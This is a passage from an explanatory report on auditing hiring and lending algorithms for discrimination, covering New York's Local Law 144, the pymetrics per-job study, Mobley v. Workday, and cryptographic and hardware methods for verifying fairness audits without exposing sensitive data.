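The ratios below 0.8 all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men and women alone. An earlier search, reported in *Null Compliance*, found 13 different audit reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This figure counts ratios rather than audits, and one audit contains many ratios, so it sounds more favourable. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one such ratio. A single low ratio in an audit therefore means little without the group sizes.

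Missing answers make the ratios still less certain. If an audit has x people of unknown race, and a group has n known applicants of whom s were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose 50 of 100 known applicants in a group were selected, the most favoured group's selection rate is also 50%, and the race of another 300 applicants is unknown. The first group's true rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%. The published impact ratio is 1, but the true one could be as low as 0.25.

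Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 on this basis. They recognise that the missing people probably do not all belong to one group, and when they assumed instead that the missing people had the same make-up as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of people whose group is unknown, which the law does not require. In the example, if the employer selected 150 of those 300 people, the group's rate would have to lie between 20% and 80%, which is a narrower range but still too wide to conclude much from.

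Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that published them. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue's hiring software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to contain some of the same results. Auditors can use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

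### Do employers comply?

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report says over 98% use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no covered tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity. Gerchick and colleagues could also find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

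In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks. The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits.

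Stricter enforcement should produce more audits. It would not make them more informative unless the city also changed what auditors have to measure.

### How a clean average can hide a disparity

The strongest evidence that pooled audits miss disparities comes from the records of one vendor, pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played pymetrics' online games, and its models scored how they played and recommended some of them to the employer. Applicants without a recommendation probably had little chance of reaching a human reviewer.

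Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every impact ratio was at least 0.90, in line with pymetrics' earlier research. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions.

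| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for all applications together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most favoured group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

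Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in two ways. First, a model may favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced, as Bana explains in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Second, jobs with no disparity can dilute the effect of one that has a large disparity. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 White applicants, and 60% of the White applicants are recommended for each job. Black applicants are recommended at the same rate for nine of the jobs, but at a rate of only 30% for the tenth. The pooled ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.95, while the ratio for the tenth job is 0.5.

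Bana says the study found roughly the first pattern, but dilution probably explains more of it. Large disparities in the opposite direction were rare, since only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

The results matter for New York because the city lets auditors pool data across positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled and separate ratios, and that its worked example seems to merge all the data. A vendor with records like these could publish ratios of 0.90 and above.

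### What testing each job requires

Testing each position separately requires much more data on race. About 60% of the applicants in the study had no recorded race, and the researchers tested a group only in positions where they had data for at least 30 applicants. They had no names, so they could not have used BISG, and they chose not to estimate race in other ways. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact because the missing data kept them from testing many positions.

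That is likely for the number of positions, but the effect on the percentages is less clear. Applicants could skip the question, and employers could stop pymetrics from asking it. Employers that allowed the question may have paid more attention to fairness than the rest, in which case the untested positions could be worse.

When groups are small, significance tests also miss all but the largest disparities. If a position has 30 Black and 300 White applicants and the model recommends 58% of the White applicants, it has to recommend fewer than about 39% of the Black applicants for the difference to be statistically significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. That is an impact ratio of 0.68, so the test would not detect a ratio of 0.75.

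Differential privacy would make such tests harder. With the settings used earlier (ε = 1), its noise would add about 10 percentage points of error to the rate for a group of 30, on top of a sampling error of about 9 points.

The records also revealed a harm that comparing groups would not show. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. To find this, the researchers had to track the same people across employers, which they could do because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID and stored race and outcomes with it. The audit therefore relied on the kind of linked data that privacy methods try to avoid, though without names.

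The study doesn't show that any employer broke the law. The researchers did not know whom the employers eventually hired, how well the scores predicted job performance, or whether a fairer model was available. Game-based tests may also behave differently from software that reads CVs. The disparities occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before use. One possible reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the data used to build and check the model for that job.

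### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, may determine how far vendors are responsible for such disparities. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued in 2023 after companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. Other plaintiffs have joined, and in June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

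Comparing outcomes by age, race and disability poses different problems. Graduation dates and work history often reveal an applicant's approximate age. Data on race usually come from voluntary answers or inference. Disability is harder still to identify, because many applicants do not disclose it and it cannot be inferred from names and addresses. The pymetrics results suggest that it will also matter whether jobs are pooled or analysed separately. If Workday's tools behave similarly, a pooled analysis could favour the company, while a separate analysis of each job could favour the plaintiffs.

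## Can the result be trusted when the audited firm supplies the data?

Workday and its customers hold most of the records that could settle Mobley's claims. A court can order them to hand over those records, and each side's experts can then check them for errors. In an audit that protects privacy, often nobody outside the firm reads the records. The arithmetic can be exact even if the firm has left people out or altered their data.

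### How an exact answer can be wrong

A firm can distort an audit's result, on purpose or by accident, even when it has no access to sensitive attributes. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, which approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south, classes half of its southern rejections as incomplete applications and leaves those 300 people out of the audit. The lender doesn't know anyone's group, but 225 of the 300 belong to group A, whose members live mainly in the south. Group A's measured approval rate rises to 500 of 775, or 64.5%, and group B's to 700 of 925, or 75.7%. The impact ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

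A firm can also test one model and use another. This may be innocent, since New York City lets employers rely on an audit for a year, and a vendor may retrain its model during that year.

The choice of period matters most in small audits. Suppose the true gap is always 20 points and 100 people from each group apply every quarter. Sampling error typically moves the measured gap by about 7 points, so a firm that reported only its best quarter of the year would report a gap of about 13 points on average. With 1,000 applicants per group, the reported gap would average about 18 points.

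### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment lets a firm lock in a model or dataset without revealing anything about it. The firm feeds the file and a long random number into a public formula and publishes the short code that results. It cannot find a different file that matches the code. If the firm publishes the code before the auditor chooses the tests, it cannot change the model to suit them. But the firm can still commit to a file of false records.

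A zero-knowledge proof lets the firm prove a statement about the committed file without revealing anything else. For example, the firm could prove that two groups' approval rates differ by less than five points. A false statement has almost no chance of passing. This method could suit Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, because an outside auditor can check the result without receiving anyone's ethnicity.

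*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses such proofs to give each customer a personal certificate. The certificate states how much another person's details, such as income, could differ from the customer's before the model might decide differently, whatever that person's sensitive attribute. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and took up 43.5 kilobytes. The models had only two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each.

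These certificates do not test for disparate impact. The lender that decides by district never uses an applicant's group, so changing the group never changes the decision, and the lender could earn good certificates despite a 20-point gap.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures the gap between groups using the firm's real customers. The firm first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Whenever the firm decides an application, the customer's software sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the decision. The firm later proves each group's approval rate across all these applications. For a random sample, it must also prove that the committed model made the decision and that its record matches the customer's commitment. Since the auditor holds a commitment for every application, it would notice if the firm left some out.

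Suppose cheating changes the measured gap by d, and the auditor checks ν applications from each group. The chance of catching the firm is at least

1 − (1 − d/2)^ν.

The lender in the loan example would have to hide 6 percentage points to lift group A's approval rate from 50% to the four-fifths threshold of 56%. Checking 152 applications from each group would catch this at least 99% of the time. Detecting smaller changes takes larger samples. The researchers checked 7,600 applications in total, so a firm that hid one point would have about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected.

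The system added about a quarter of a second to each customer's request. The final audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a simple model. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, the researchers estimate 9.7 seconds per application.

OATH hides the data from the auditor, but the firm sees every customer's sensitive attribute alongside the decision, which is the centralization that methods in earlier sections try to avoid. OATH's guarantee assumes that customers are real and truthful and that nobody colludes. To make a model fair, the system gives each group its own score cutoff, which would probably be disparate treatment in American lending or hiring, although the audit would also work with a single cutoff.

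*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups without using individual records. It uses the model's weights and statistics about the population, such as the difference between groups' average incomes. If a score rises by two points for every $1,000 of income, and group A's average income is $10,000 lower, income alone lowers its average score by 20 points. The system produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The statistics could come from a census, but applicants may differ from the general population, as the low share of Black mortgage applicants shows. The limit may also be well above the real gap.

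*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes generating test cases from a public random source, such as a lottery draw, after the firm has fixed its model. The firm runs on the order of 1/g² tests once, where g is the required precision, and each auditor then runs about 1/g tests to check a claim. Ignoring constant factors, a precision of two percentage points requires 2,500 tests by the firm and 50 by each auditor. But the cases are synthetic, so the result depends on how closely they resemble real applicants.

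### Attested hardware

The protected memory that hides data during a joint calculation can also be used to prove which model produced a result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, load the model, the test program and the test data into such memory. The chip then signs a statement linking all three to the result, and a public log stores the statement. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

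The researchers tried this on Amazon's servers with an 8-billion-parameter language model. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Credit models usually need far less computation, so the extra cost should matter less for them. The parties can repeat the audit on chips from several suppliers so that the result doesn't depend on trusting one company, but then a flaw in any of those chips could leak the data.

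### Checking where the records came from

Neither a proof nor a signed statement from a chip shows that a dataset is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which describes another proof system, assumes that someone has already authenticated the data and does not consider forged datasets. In ZkAudit, a system that the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the firm proves that its model came from a particular training dataset, and auditors can later request other checks on the model and the dataset, but the training data could still be false.

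To test the data's origin, an auditor has to compare it with records the firm did not prepare. A sample from the firm's own file can reveal altered entries but not omitted people, so the auditor should draw the sample from an outside list. Credit bureaus, for example, log lenders' requests for credit reports. An auditor with legal access to those logs could pick 30 applicants at random and look for them in the audit file. If the lender had left out 300 of its 2,000 applicants, the chance of finding all 30 would be below 1%. The auditor would learn that these 30 people had applied, a small loss of privacy compared with opening the whole file.

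Auditors can also send their own test cases to the live system, as the Student Borrower Protection Center did with Upstart. This requires no data from the firm and tests the model that customers face, but it does not measure the disparity among real applicants. A firm that recognises the test cases could also treat them differently from real applications.

### How much access does an auditor need?

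In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how the data an auditor receives affects the audit's result. They built models to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and public health insurance coverage among 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. Some simulated auditors received only totals for each group. Others received individual records, either with or without the model's predictions. Those without the predictions had to rebuild the model themselves.

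The table shows how often an estimate from degraded individual records fell within the 95% range from complete records. The first two rows average the published results for both datasets, each with a low and a high disparity.

| What the auditor received | With predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% of the records | 68% | 68% |
| Records without the least important input | 54% | 25% |
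| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Synthetic records | 7% at most | 8% at most |

This is a strict measure, because an estimate can fall outside the range and still lead to the right conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues consider wrong conclusions very unlikely when the records are complete and the sample is reasonably large. But when the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of samples of 500. These figures also include differences between models, because the researchers retrained the model for every split.

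Synthetic data did worst. One generator made every model look fair, even where the researchers had created a large disparity by reassigning people between groups. Any proof that relies on synthetic test cases could miss a disparity in the same way.

Totals with differential privacy were reliable enough to interpret with ε = 0.5 even for 1,000 people, and with ε = 0.05 for more than 5,000. Totals have also served as legal evidence. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to assess the tax administration's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and the analysis supported a finding of indirect discrimination.

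In the simulation, the firm always counted honestly, and the auditor always knew everyone's true group. Totals are accurate because the firm calculates them from its complete records, but this also makes them the hardest form of data to check. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing totals but don't think they should replace access to individual records.

### Comparing several groups with few queries

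A firm may limit how many questions an auditor can ask its model, partly because thousands of answers could help someone copy it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to learn more from each question. The auditor submits data on one person from every group, and the firm returns only the differences between the model's decisions. The answer is −1 if the model denies the person from group A and approves the one from group B, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average answer over random pairs gives the gap in approval rates, which is −0.20 in the loan example.

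An answer of 0 shows only that the model made the same decision for both people. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and in the loan example half of all random pairs would produce 1 or −1. The method saves questions by tracking which patterns of decisions fit the answers so far and asking only about people on whom those patterns disagree.

In tests on three datasets, the method's error after 1,000 questions was generally much smaller than that of simple sampling or of rebuilding the model, although rebuilding was sometimes exact. Ajarra and Basu also simulated a firm that altered answers to hide a disparity. On the COMPAS data, the error rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points when each answer had a 40% chance of being attacked. They defend against such attacks by asking about several similar people and taking the most common answer. This depends on the firm leaving most answers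 alone, so a firm that used a separate model for auditors could defeat it.

The auditor must also start with a pool of people whose groups are known. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which applies a similar approach to language models, needs both group labels and correct answers for its test cases. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), which covers firms that change a model after the audit, also assumes the groups are known. If an auditor inferred race instead, wrong labels would distort the measured gap, however many questions the auditor asked. These methods are therefore better suited to tests that use CVs written by the auditor, or volunteers who have stated their group, than to audits of applicants whose race nobody recorded.

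### From a gap to a remedy

A firm can have a reliable measurement and still not know what to change. In the district example, comparing the groups within each district would show no gap, which suggests that location is the source. That comparison needs eight counts instead of four. Adding five income bands would raise the number to 40, with an average of only 100 people in each combination of group, district and income. Dividing the data further to find a cause reveals more about individuals and makes the results less precise.

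Ajarra and Basu's method also reports how the disparity varies with each input. On the COMPAS data, it was larger among people with several earlier arrests. They caution that such patterns do not show causes. Arrests might drive the disparity, or they might be correlated with something else that does. To find out, a developer would have to retrain the model without that input and measure the disparity again.

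Searching for a less discriminatory model, as Upstart's monitor did, requires more measurements. Each exact answer can reveal more about who belongs to which group, as Hamman and colleagues' attack showed. Repeated testing can also mislead the firm. Suppose it tests 40 versions of a model on 1,000 applicants from each group, and every version has a true gap of 20 points. If the sampling errors were independent, the version that looked fairest would show a gap of about 15 points by luck. Similar models tested on the same applicants share much of their error, so the gap would usually be understated by less, but the firm should still measure its final choice on new applicants.

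### Who decides what counts as fair?

McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve warn in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer can misrepresent people, expand surveillance, and let the organisations that hold the data decide what counts as unfair treatment.

Zero-knowledge proofs can make this last problem worse. A lender that picks its own permitted gap can set it at 25 points and truthfully prove that its 20-point gap is below the limit. OATH and FairZK both define fairness as a comparison of two groups, so a firm could compare White applicants with everyone else, and good results for one minority could hide poor results for another. People also have little chance to object to how an audit classifies them. An Iranian American counted as White may never find out, and if the firm deletes its estimates after each test, as LinkedIn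 does, no record remains to correct. Zaccour and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which an organisation shares poor data and claims to be transparent while disparities stay hidden.

The usual reply is that the alternative is often no measurement. Airbnb's categories are crude, but without them the company would not have learned how little it had achieved by hiding guests' photos from hosts. This reply is convincing when a firm would otherwise measure nothing, but weaker when the firm offers its own certificate to a regulator who could have demanded the records.

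Firms can meet part of the objection without giving up privacy. Before a firm commits to its data, someone else can set the groups, the measure, the period and the permitted gap, ideally after consulting the people affected. Zaccour and colleagues similarly recommend consulting independent researchers and others about which statistics to release and which groups to compare. But even a well-designed audit cannot show whether the decision about a particular rejected applicant was wrong. To find that out, the applicant needs an explanation and a way to appeal.
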